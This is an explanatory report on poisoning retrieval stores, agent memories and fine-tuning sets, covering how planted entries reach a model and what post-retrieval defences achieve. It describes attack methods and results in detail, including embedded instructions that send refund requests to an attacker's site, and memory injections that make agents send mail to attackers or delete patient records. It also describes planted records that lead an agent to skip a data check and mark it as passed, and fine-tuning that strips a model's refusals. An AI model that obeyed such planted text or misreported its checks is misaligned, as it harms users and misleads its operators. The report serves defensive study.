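# Poisoned Data in Vector Stores and Fine-Tuning Sets: How It Changes Deployed AI Systems and Which Controls Apply

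## What are vector stores and fine-tuning, and who can write to them?

Data poisoning means adding or changing data so that an AI system that uses it behaves as an attacker wants. Many of the systems at risk are assistants that run on a large language model, a program that generates text. Most organisations that run such an assistant adapt a model built by another developer, usually in one of two ways. Some connect the model to a searchable collection of documents, commonly a vector store. Others train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. Both methods cost much less than building a model, but anyone who can write to the documents or the examples has some influence over what the assistant tells its users.

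### How training sets a model's behaviour

A language model is a network of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets the connection's strength, and training adjusts these weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes a very large body of mostly public text and predicts, at each point, the next token (a word or a piece of a word). An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so organisations such as shops and hospitals do not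 attempt it.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the most common form, supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with the answer the owner wants. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from different text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, contrasts the large quantity of low-quality internet data used in pretraining with the small quantity of high-quality answers used in supervised fine-tuning. The set can be so small that one contractor could write a good part of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model.

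Developers also fine-tune models on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a separate reward model to predict these preferences, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The preferences are training data, so a rater who submits false ones is tampering with that data as much as someone who rewrites an example answer.

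Fine-tuning can leave a model's original weights unchanged. LoRA, a popular method that takes less compute, trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which the owner can keep or share as a separate file. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, count this as fine-tuning and note that adapters are commonly shared openly. Someone who downloads an adapter takes on the effects of training data they may never see.

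OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company closed the service on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and the remaining active customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Models already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Anyone can still fine-tune a model whose weights they can download.

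### How a vector store supplies an answer

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant on its website and has a returns policy document that allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. The model's pretraining data probably did not include this policy, so when a customer asks about returning a jacket bought three weeks ago, the model alone can only guess.

The shop could train the rule into the model, using a few hundred past conversations in which staff applied the 30 days. The rule would then be stored in the model's weights, where nobody can read it, and the shop would have to train again if it moved to 14 days. Alternatively, the shop can leave the model unchanged and have software look up the policy each time a customer asks, so that a change of policy means changing one document. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which a team at Facebook AI Research introduced in 2020.

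Before any customer arrives, software splits each document into chunks. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a chunk that is too large blurs its central point, while one that is too small breaks up the meaning. OpenAI hosts a vector store for developers, and its *Retrieval* guide gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk, with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours. With those settings, every token in a long document falls into two chunks, except near the start and end. One altered paragraph in the middle of the shop's terms and conditions would therefore appear in at least two entries.

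Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. According to OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* guide, a small distance between two embeddings suggests that their texts are closely related. The vector store is the database that holds each chunk with its embedding.

An example in the *Retrieval* guide shows the advantage of embedding search over keyword search. For a query asking when "we" went to the moon, a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 has the highest embedding similarity, 65%, even though it shares no words with the query and scores 0% on keywords. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on keywords but only 28% by embedding.

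When a customer asks something, the retriever converts the question into an embedding as well, compares it with the stored ones and returns the *k* closest chunks. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, t) = (q · t) / (|q| |t|)

Here q is the query's embedding, t is a stored text's embedding, q · t is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |q| and |t| are the lengths of the two vectors. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the customer's question about the jacket has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the shop's store holds three texts.

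| Stored text | Embedding | Calculation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns policy: refunds within 30 days | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| How to exchange a faulty item | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.8 |
| Opening hours | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.6 |

All four embeddings have length 1 (for the query, 0.8² + 0.6² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1), so the division changes nothing. OpenAI also scales its embeddings to length 1, and its *Embeddings FAQ* notes that ranking by straight-line distance then gives the same order as ranking by cosine. With *k* = 2, the retriever returns the returns policy and the exchange page, but not the opening hours.

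This calculation does not depend on whether a text is true, how old it is or who wrote it. A false returns policy with similar wording would score about the same. Because the system retrieves a fixed number of texts, any new text that scored above 0.8 would push the exchange page out.

OpenAI's vector store returns up to 10 results by default and up to 50 on request, and a developer can set a minimum score. Many systems combine embeddings with keyword matching, which Mu and colleagues describe as the mainstream approach by now. A system may also run a reranker, a second model that processes the query together with each retrieved passage and then reorders the passages. Reranking is slower per passage than comparing stored embeddings, so it runs only on the passages the initial search returns.

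Finally, the software combines the shop's standing instructions, the retrieved chunks and the customer's question into a single text, and the model uses it to answer that yes, three weeks is within the 30 days. Combining them creates a weakness because, as NIST observes, a language model does not receive data and instructions through separate channels. A retrieved passage can therefore contain an embedded instruction, text that the model obeys as a command although it arrived as reference material. Security researchers also call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker never has to touch the model or the customer's question, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole account of the field on this point. Of the 64 attack studies it covers, 42 begin by getting content into the store before any retrieval.

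### Who can write to each source

People can write to a source without having an account on it. If the shop's software copies a supplier's web page into the vector store every night, the supplier can write to the vector store, and so can anyone who breaks into the supplier's website.

| Writer | The shop's vector store | The shop's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Edit policies and help articles | Write example answers, pick past chats for training |
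| Contractors | Draft or translate help articles | Write example answers, compare pairs of answers |
| Suppliers | Send manuals and product sheets | Sell ready-made sets of examples |
| Public websites | Host pages that the software copies in | Host text that the shop turns into examples |
| Uploaders | Attach files that the software indexes | Publish datasets on open platforms |
| Users who give feedback | Post reviews and corrections that the software indexes | Rate answers, which become preference data |
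| Agents that save their own notes | Add notes that later searches return | Produce transcripts that the shop trains on |

Not every organization has all of these. The two columns can also overlap, because in OpenAI's interface a developer can use an uploaded file for a vector store, a fine-tuning job or both.

The case that outsiders can write to vector stores is fairly concrete. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes possible attacks by people who edit Wikipedia, people who post fake news or host malicious sites, and insiders at a company with a private store. It cites an earlier estimate, which it calls conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Wikipedia is unusually open, however. A store that holds only the shop's own policies gives attackers far fewer ways in, and an insider is the more plausible threat there.

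There is less evidence on fine-tuning sets. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often gather this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied how feasible this is in practice less well than they have studied tampering with the public web. NIST notes that developers may also intentionally collect fine-tuning examples and preference judgements from a large number of people. Other developers start from public datasets. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) counts over 100,000 of these on Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and data.

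User feedback can reach either a vector store or a fine-tuning set. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, developers often gather feedback after release and update their systems by repeatedly fine-tuning them and connecting external databases. Whether one customer's thumbs-down affects a model's weights depends on the operator, and operators rarely publish how they filter feedback.

Agents are the newest writers on the list. An agent runs a model in a loop and lets it use tools, such as a browser or an email account, to carry out a task. Many agents save notes and retrieve them later, much as the shop's assistant retrieves its policy. Xu and colleagues describe several attacks that plant records in such a memory and so affect later retrieval, planning and actions. When an agent summarises a web page into its own memory, the page's author can in effect write to that memory without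 any employee seeing the entry.

Plenty of vector stores copy in public web pages, so outsiders, such as Wikipedia editors, can influence what those stores contain. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that arbitrary web participants can influence pretraining data by publishing on the web but cannot reach the later stages of a system's life, including retrieval bases and agent memory. The claim does seem right for a set of examples that a company's own staff write.

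It would help to have a record of provenance, meaning where a piece of data came from, who changed it and when. Partial records are common. OpenAI's search results, for instance, include the name of the file each chunk came from. But the shop can't tell from a file name which of six people last edited the paragraph on refunds.

### What counts as poisoning

Vector-store poisoning means adding or altering stored entries so that a system that retrieves them behaves as the attacker wants. It does not change the model's weights, and a poisoned entry has an effect only when the system retrieves it for a question and the model follows it. Fine-tuning poisoning means adding or altering fine-tuning examples for the same purpose. It changes the weights, because training fits the model to the bad examples along with the good ones.

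Poisoning a vector store has no settled name. NIST reserves "data poisoning" for training data and treats tampering with a RAG database as a technique of indirect prompt injection, even when the planted text contains a false statement and no command. Zou and colleagues call such tampering "knowledge corruption", and Xu and colleagues call it "knowledge poisoning". Someone who searches for guidance on data poisoning may therefore find advice that does not cover vector stores at all.

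A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a certain condition, the trigger, is present. A backdoored version of the shop's assistant might quote 30 days to nearly everyone but a different period whenever a message mentions one particular product. Ordinary testing would probably miss it, because testers have no reason to try that product. Early research used single words as triggers. Li and colleagues list much broader triggers used since then, including long text templates, themes and the language of the request, and they recommend thinking of a trigger as a class of patterns. Poisoned training can also do damage without a trigger, for instance by making a model refuse too few or too many requests in general. Li and colleagues call this safety alignment drift, and in their tests even harmless fine-tuning examples could cause it without an attacker.

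The word "attack" also covers cases where the person doing the fine-tuning wants the bad behaviour. Someone downloads a model, or uploads examples to a fine-tuning service, to remove the model's refusals. NIST calls this fine-tuning circumvention. Nobody has corrupted that person's data, and controls on who may edit it are useless because the editor is the attacker. This report covers the other case, in which an outsider or disloyal insider corrupts data that belongs to an owner with honest intentions. Studies of the two cases share methods and sometimes appear in the same chapter, so a reader who sees an alarming figure about fine-tuning attacks should check whether the data's owner was the attacker or the victim.

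Most such figures are attack success rates. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the system gives the output that the attacker chose. For *M* target questions, Zou and colleagues in effect compute

ASR = (number of questions that get the attacker's answer) / *M*

If an attacker wants the shop's assistant to quote a false refund period, and it does so for 90 of 100 test questions about refunds, the rate is 90%. For a backdoor, the test inputs all contain the trigger, so a model that misbehaved on every input, with or without the trigger, would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also report how often the model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger and, separately, on inputs containing something that resembles the trigger.

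Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker can add a set number of texts for each target question, and Souly and colleagues assume that the attacker can change a fixed number of training examples. An attack success rate of 90% under either assumption applies only once the bad data is in place. How likely an attacker is to get it there depends on who the owner allows to write to the vector store or fine-tuning set.

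## How can a few stored entries change what a system says?

Suppose someone has added one false entry to the shop's vector store, a returns policy that allows refunds within 7 days instead of 30. The entry has no effect until a customer asks about refunds. Then the retriever returns it, the model bases its answer on it, and a customer who bought a jacket three weeks ago is wrongly told it is too late for a refund.

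### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

The attack can fail in two ways. The retriever may not return the false passage, or the model may receive it and still answer correctly, perhaps because the real policy was retrieved too. Zou and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a planted text. The retrieval condition is that the text must be among the *k* passages the retriever returns for the target question. The generation condition is that the text must lead the model to the attacker's answer once it is in the model's input. They check the generation condition with the planted text as the only passage, reasoning that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside other passages.

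Formally, the attacker looks for the set of planted texts *G* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

(1/*M*) × Σ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ ], summed over i = 1, …, *M*

D is the set of texts already in the store, Qᵢ is one of *M* target questions, and Rᵢ is the answer the attacker wants for it. E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G) is the set of *k* texts that the retriever returns from the combined store. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the attack success rate. *G* appears only inside E, so a planted text can affect the answer only if the retriever returns it.

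To change an answer, a planted text must be retrieved and must also lead the model to the attacker's answer, and a text can easily do one without the other. Zou and colleagues tested strings of random characters that another team's method had tuned for retrieval. On one set of questions, these strings made up 99% of the retrieved texts, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 1% of the questions because the strings contained nothing to base an answer on. Strings tuned only to force the answer out of the model did no better, since the retriever never returned them. False passages not adapted for retrieval made up 48% of the retrieved texts and succeeded on 69% of the questions. On a second set of questions, such passages made up 99% of the retrieved texts and succeeded every time. How much an attacker needs to tailor a text seems to depend a good deal on the questions.

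### Five entries among 2.7 million

The main experiment in *PoisonedRAG* used Natural Questions, a public set of real search queries, with a store of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. The researchers picked 100 questions with short factual answers. For each one, they had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer, checked by hand that it was wrong, and planted five texts in the store that supported it. The retriever returned five passages per question. The simulated attacker could not see the store's contents, query the model or inspect the retriever.

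The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Before the attack, it had answered 70% of them correctly. The success rate was 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts, and 91% on MS-MARCO, which uses web documents. A program counted a response as a success if it contained the attacker's answer, so it could have counted responses that mentioned the false answer only to reject it. When the researchers read the Natural Questions responses themselves, they found a success rate of 98%.

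The main model was Google's PaLM 2, and the others were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small open models of the same generation. These models are now old, so although the 97% figure is good evidence that the mechanism works, it is a poor forecast for a system built today.

Five planted texts among 2.7 million, about one in 536,000, can change an answer because the model receives only the *k* texts that score highest for the question. A planted text reaches the model whenever fewer than *k* other texts score higher. Nearly all of the 2.7 million texts concern other subjects and score low, so adding ten million more like them would make no difference. Zou and colleagues repeated the test on a store of 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages, almost eight times as large, and the success rate on the same questions was still 95%.

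The number of genuine texts on the same subject matters much more. In the shop's small store, where *k* is 2, one false policy that displaced the exchange page would reach the model together with the real policy. Two false policies that both scored above the real policy's 0.96 would displace the real policy too. If the shop had six genuine documents about refunds, all worded much like customers' questions, a planted entry would have to outscore at least five of them to be retrieved.

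In the main experiment, the researchers planted five texts and the retriever returned five passages. On average, 96% of the returned passages were planted, so the model usually had no other text to use. The attack succeeded less often when the retriever returned more than five passages, because the extra ones were genuine. It also succeeded less often when fewer of the five passages were planted.

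Outnumbering the accurate texts on a question helps an attacker but isn't necessary. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, say it is often unrealistic to assume that an attacker can do this for every question. Their own attack plants a single text per question, and they report higher success rates than earlier methods on several datasets.

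The damage is also hard to notice. Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned system 1,000 unrelated questions. The retriever returned a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. A shop that tested its assistant on opening hours, delivery and gift cards would find nothing wrong.

### Why models follow what they retrieve

The target questions concerned public facts, and the models could probably have answered a fair number of them from pretraining, but they gave the planted answer anyway. One reason is that the model in a RAG system has standing instructions to answer from the supplied passages, and developers train models to follow instructions. The other is that models predict each token from the text before it, so several passages containing the same answer just above the question make that answer very likely to come next.

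The owner usually wants the model to follow retrieved documents over its training. Pretraining data stops at some date, and companies later change their chief executives and refund periods. If the shop moves from 30 days to 14, the assistant should follow the new document even if the model's weights somehow contain the old rule. A model that discounted every passage that contradicted its training would fail in the cases for which people use retrieval. Often the model has learned nothing about the shop's policy in training, and it has no independent way to check what the document says.

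Mu and colleagues describe the weakness as over-trust in the context. That is fair, but it implies that the model could simply trust the context less, and it isn't obvious how. A false returns policy and a newly revised one can look identical. They differ in who wrote them and with what authority, which the similarity score doesn't measure.

In most of the tests behind the 97% figure, nearly all the retrieved passages gave the same answer, so the figure also doesn't show that models always use retrieved text over what they learned in training. When only a few of the five passages were planted, the models still answered some questions from the genuine ones.

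### What a planted entry can do

The false returns policy is the simplest kind of poisoning. Xu and colleagues survey attack studies that cover several other kinds, and the jacket question can show how they differ.

| Kind of entry | What the attacker plants | What the customer with the jacket gets |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A returns policy with a 7-day limit | A polite answer that the 7 days are over |
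| Embedded instruction | Text addressed to the assistant that tells it to send refund requests to an outside website | A link to the attacker's site |
| Entry that causes refusal | Text that leads the model to decline refund questions | No answer |
| Slanted selection of opinion | Many one-sided reviews of the jacket's maker | The correct 30 days, but a lopsided reply if they ask whether the maker is any good |
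| Entry that acts only on certain queries | Any of the above, built to surface only when the question has a chosen feature | The correct 30 days, unless the question has that feature |

The difference between a false statement and an embedded instruction matters most for defence. With the 7-day policy, the model correctly treats the document as information and reports what it contains, but the information is false. The harm is limited to questions the document bears on. An employee who compared the entry with the shop's real policy would spot the error, but a filter that looked for commands would find none.

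An embedded instruction does not have to contain a false claim about refunds, and it can affect more than refund answers. If the assistant can send emails or issue payments, an attacker can include instructions to do those things too. A system that reliably separated commands from data would block this attack, but it would still quote the 7-day policy.

Some evidence suggests that injected instructions are easier to detect when phrased as commands than as plain statements or polite requests. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) asked a current language model to look for injected instructions in two versions of the same attacks. It flagged 85% of those phrased as commands and 6% of the others.

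Zou and colleagues also compared planted instructions with planted false statements. On Natural Questions, the instructions succeeded on 62% of targets and the false statements on 97%. The retriever returned the instructions less often, so this gap does not show that models follow false statements more readily than instructions. On HotpotQA, where the retriever returned nearly all of the instructions, they succeeded on 93% of targets.

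Entries that cause refusals reduce the system's availability rather than its accuracy: the assistant stops answering customers' questions on one subject. These refusals can look like ordinary caution, so the owner may take a while to suspect the data.

Slanted selections are harder to identify, because every planted review could be a defensible opinion and the distortion lies in which opinions are retrieved. *FlippedRAG* and *Topic-FlipRAG*, both in Xu and colleagues' survey, describe attacks meant to shift an answer's stance in this way. The effect is also hard to measure. An attack success rate needs an answer that is clearly the attacker's, so Zou and colleagues used only questions with specific factual answers. That rate can't capture a reply that leans 20% further towards one side.

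Whether the system retrieves a planted entry always depends partly on the question. With a triggered entry, the attacker ties retrieval to a particular feature of the question, such as a word or theme, which may be unrelated to the subject. Researchers often call this a backdoor, the same term they use for triggers trained into a model, but this trigger works through retrieval, and deleting the entry removes the behaviour.

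*PoisonedRAG* assumes that the attacker knows the target questions in advance. Questions about refunds are easy to predict, because customers ask much the same thing over and over. Other attacks don't require this knowledge. Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues cover, 31 involve attacks on a range of questions or records that the attacker does not know beforehand, although that count includes attempts to extract private data as well as poisoning.

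### When the system writes its own entries

In the cases so far, the attacker, or someone the attacker deceived, put the entry into the store. Agents with a memory write entries themselves, and their record of a task may be a summary, a list of facts or the full transcript.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that misstates the user's wishes and includes a request to send outgoing invoices to an additional address. An agent without memory that follows the email may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the request as the user's preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has dropped out of the model's input. The paper also cites recent reports from security teams that describe this risk.

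An attacker doesn't have to break into an agent's memory store, because the agent writes the entries itself. But the planted content has to survive being saved before it can be retrieved and influence the output, and some memory systems rewrite or condense what they save.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), an early study, assumed an attacker who could write records directly into the agent's memory, knew the internals of the embedding model, and could get a trigger into the user's instruction. The attacker wanted the agent to take a harmful action whenever the trigger appeared and to work normally otherwise. The researchers tried to make a driving agent stop suddenly and a health-records agent delete patient data, and they also attacked a question-answering agent. They planted 20 of the roughly 23,000 past experiences in the driving agent's memory, and 2 records among roughly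 700 in the health agent's.

The abstract of *AgentPoison* gives an average attack success rate above 80%. That figure matches the share of triggered tests, 81%, in which every record the agent retrieved was a planted one. The harmful end effect, such as a collision, occurred in about 63% of triggered tests, and some of the harm apparently came about in ways the attacker had not planned. When the health agent ran on Llama 3, it chose the attacker's action in only 8% to 22% of the cases where it had retrieved planted records, yet the researchers counted the end effect in 66% to 69% of tests. Performance without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point on average.

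Attacks that rely on a trigger in the user's query are limited because an attacker can rarely edit what other users type. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs neither a trigger nor write access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who sends queries and sees the replies. These queries lead the agent to produce misleading reasoning, which it then saves as a record of past work. The aim is to make the agent confuse one item with another when it serves later users, so that it returns the wrong patient's prescription or buys a different product from the one requested.

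Across three kinds of agent, 98.2% of the injection attempts produced the intended record, and 76.8% of later queries about the victim got the attacker's reasoning. The second rate ranged from 57% for swapped patients to 99% for a shopping agent. The attack depends on the attacker and the victims sharing a memory, which Dong and colleagues argue is common in existing agent frameworks. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account.

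The memories in these tests were also nearly empty. The health agent started with four records and the other agents with none, and each handled between 30 and 50 harmless queries during the attack. When the researchers raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for swapped patients but stayed above 80% for swapped medications and for shopping. Dong and colleagues suspect that questions about different patients are so short and alike that harmless records crowd out the planted ones. If so, planted records compete with harmless ones to be retrieved, as a false returns policy does.

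*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack on agents that save records of successful tasks and retrieve similar ones to imitate in new work. The attack plants records that look like past successes but contain unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check and marking it as passed. The attacker only needs to supply a document, such as the notes that accompany a piece of software, but the agent must both read the document and run the code in it.

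Srivastava and He put 10 planted records among 100 harmless ones and ran 12 ordinary data-analysis queries. The planted records were 9% of the store but 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved, or 47.9%. The agent combined keyword search with embedding search and kept the top results of both, so a planted record needed to match on only one of them. Srivastava and He write that the agent then adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but their figures measure only retrieval. If an agent runs code from a stranger's document, the attacker could also do harm directly, which is a more urgent problem than poisoned memory. The planted records, however, remain after the document is gone.

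Torres and colleagues assumed the least access. Their attacker only sends the user an email or a calendar invitation, which anyone can do. In one scenario, the email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address and, when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, sends the message to the attacker. The email contains a false statement but no command, and office workers receive and act on emails like it every week.

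The tests covered 16 such scenarios, five memory designs and four language models. About 98% of the planted messages reached the memory intact, and the agents acted on about 60%. The least vulnerable design, with rates between 28% and 63%, stores past action plans and treats them as examples instead of facts. Here too the memory was small, containing a single simulated working week.

### How long a planted memory lasts

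In most of these experiments, researchers plant a record and test for it soon afterwards. Yang and colleagues instead followed agents through long series of tasks. They planted one piece of text in one tool result, such as a message the agent had looked up, then let the agent carry on with ordinary work in up to 60 sessions. The agents ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 model, with five openly available memory systems. The table covers series of tasks within one area, such as banking or travel. The last column shows results for planted text that the researchers had refined against the memory system being tested.

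| Memory system | Runs in which the memory stored the text | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | The same, with refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

The success rates are much lower than those in the earlier studies, partly because they cover every later task, not only questions chosen to bring up the planted record. The systems also stop the attack at different stages. Mem0 extracts facts from a session before saving them, and this step often dropped the planted text. Graphiti saved nearly everything but retrieves short statements about how things are related. In one run that the researchers inspected, the store contained the planted text word for word, but the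 retrieved statements omitted it.

Planted text can also spread when an agent retrieves it, acts on it, and saves a record of having done so. That record then supports the original. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of later sessions that retrieved planted content drew at least some of it from records written after the first one. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such records can make an instruction look like an established practice. Deleting only the original entry would leave the others in place.

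When the tasks came from several areas, the agent did what the attacker wanted less often as sessions passed in every system except Letta. Letta keeps a core memory constantly in the model's input, and its rate stayed at around 15% after 30 sessions.

A long harmless history had a stronger effect. Yang and colleagues filled each memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, some 500 messages, before planting the text. Most systems stored it as often as before but retrieved it far less. The agents did what the attacker wanted in at most 5% of later tasks, and in none with Letta, previously the most vulnerable system. An assistant with months of real use is therefore probably harder to attack than the nearly empty ones in most experiments. But a single success may be all the attacker needs, and with Memora, the agent still carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of the runs.

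## How often do poisoned entries succeed, and what stops them?

Success rates are hard to compare across studies because researchers use different models and questions, plant different numbers of texts and count successes differently. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) kept most of these factors constant. It tested five attacks against eight language models on three sets of 100 questions, and five defences on six of the models. For each question, the attacker could add one document of at most 100 words, about what someone with access to a single help article in the shop's store could do. The attacker knew the question and its correct answer but had no access to the retriever, the model or the other documents.

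### One planted passage against eight models

The retriever returned five passages per question, so a planted passage reached the model alongside four genuine ones. The attacks differed in how that passage argued for the wrong answer. The table gives success rates, averaged over the three question sets, for the four models the study classes as frontier models.

| What the planted passage does | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
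|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the wrong answer | 34% | 54% | 41% | 43% |
| Supports it with invented citations | 52% | 63% | 38% | 44% |
| Pushes it in the style of an instruction | 45% | 94% | 55% | 37% |
| Presents it as an update to older sources | 46% | 84% | 79% | 52% |
| Names the correct answer and denies it | 52% | 69% | 40% | 52% |

The last row shows the study's own attack, whose success rate averaged 52.3% on GPT-4o, 69.3% on GPT-5.2 and 39.7% on GPT-5.5. Even on GPT-5.5, passages that presented the wrong answer as an update succeeded on 69% to 91% of the questions, depending on the set. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned the correct answer can reject a flat contradiction, but cannot tell from its training whether the fact has changed since. If they are right, the risk is greater for a shop than for an encyclopedia, because refund periods change.

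On the four smaller or cheaper models in the study, the strongest attack had an average success rate between 87% and 90%. All five attacks did worse on the frontier group. The denial attack's success rate was about 30 percentage points lower, while the rates for plain assertion and for updates were only about 12 points lower. Each number in the table is based on 300 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

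Adding genuine passages barely helped. On two of the small models, the denial attack succeeded 83% to 93% of the time, whether the planted passage was retrieved alone or with up to 19 genuine ones. That seems to contradict the original PoisonedRAG experiments, in which retrieving more passages lowered the success rate. The likely explanation is that extra passages help only if they state the correct answer, and most don't.

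In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested how adding more texts with correct answers to the store affects poisoning attacks. For most questions, only one of the top five texts retrieved from the original Natural Questions store contained the correct answer. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 62% of questions with the original store, 11% with a moderately enriched store and 3% with a heavily enriched one. The update attack was more resistant, with its success rate falling from 88% to 50% and then 20%.

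These reductions are large for a measure that doesn't detect anything, but the repetition makes updates harder. A shop that states its refund period on six pages has to change all six when the period moves to 14 days, and any page the staff forget will contradict the new policy, much as a planted entry would.

### Newer models

Poisoning studies have been slow to cover the stronger models released since GPT-5.5. The test that comes closest to being up to date uses web search rather than a vector store. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on ten models to recommend products. The agents searched about 72,000 genuine pages mixed with 770 planted pages promoting nonexistent brands.

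Bi and colleagues counted only the runs in which an agent came across a planted brand. When the planted pages simply asserted that the brand was good, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed it in 30% of these runs and GPT-5.6-sol in 33%. When the pages added apparent corroboration, such as ratings and certifications, the rates were 52% and 47%. These rates are somewhat high because a lukewarm "worth considering" counted as an endorsement. The brands were invented for the test, so no model could have learned about them in pretraining. In that respect, the task is closer than a trivia question to asking about one shop's refund period.

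Agents with a memory seem harder to steer when the planted text is a command to act. In the MemoryDojo experiments by Yang and colleagues, an agent on GPT-5.6-Luna that had retrieved the planted text did what the attacker wanted in roughly a quarter of tasks with four of the memory systems and in 14% with Mem0. After the researchers refined the text against each system, the rate reached 64% with Letta.

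More capable models can be more vulnerable to some attacks. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes one that succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions targets with Gemini 2.0 Flash but 46% with the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The attack depends on the model connecting separate pieces of planted evidence, which the weaker model often failed to do.

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested five models on planted documents that contained harmful security advice, such as how to switch off login checks. The attack succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios (46.7%) on GPT-5.3 and 14 of 15 (93.3%) on Llama 4, with the other three models in between. With so few scenarios, a standard 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.3 runs from about 25% to 70%. Llama 4 is very probably more vulnerable than GPT-5.3, but the order of the models in between could easily be chance. Thornton put the planted documents straight into the model's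 input, so the rates don't account for the chance that a retriever would have missed them.

### Defences that act after retrieval

The five defences in the *DenialRAG* study all assume that the planted document is already in the store. One rephrases the user's question before the search, since the planted passage may match the new wording less closely. InstructRAG tells the model to judge the retrieved passages critically. TrustRAG groups similar passages and drops those that conflict with the others or with what the model learned in training. AstuteRAG has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge before it answers. RobustRAG gets a separate answer from each group of passages and puts the answers to a vote.

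The next table averages Zhurekbay and colleagues' results over the five attacks and three question sets. Lower values are better for the owner.

| Model | No defence | Rephrased question | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 68% | 70% | 58% | 55% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 70% | 60% | 58% | 30% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 72% | 40% | 57% | 26% | 18% |
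| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 65% | 21% | 53% | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 70% | 20% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 46% | 42% | 17% | 33% | 43% | 9% |

Rephrasing the question does almost nothing, which makes sense: a passage about refund periods is still close to a reworded question about refund periods.

**Sceptical prompting.** InstructRAG's results depend on the model. It cut the average from 73% to 20% on GPT-5.2 but barely changed it on Mistral 7B. An instruction to be critical only helps a model that can tell which passage to criticise. With a weak model, it can make the attack succeed more often. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) gave Llama 3 8B a short instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, with one planted passage per question. The share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on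 Natural Questions.

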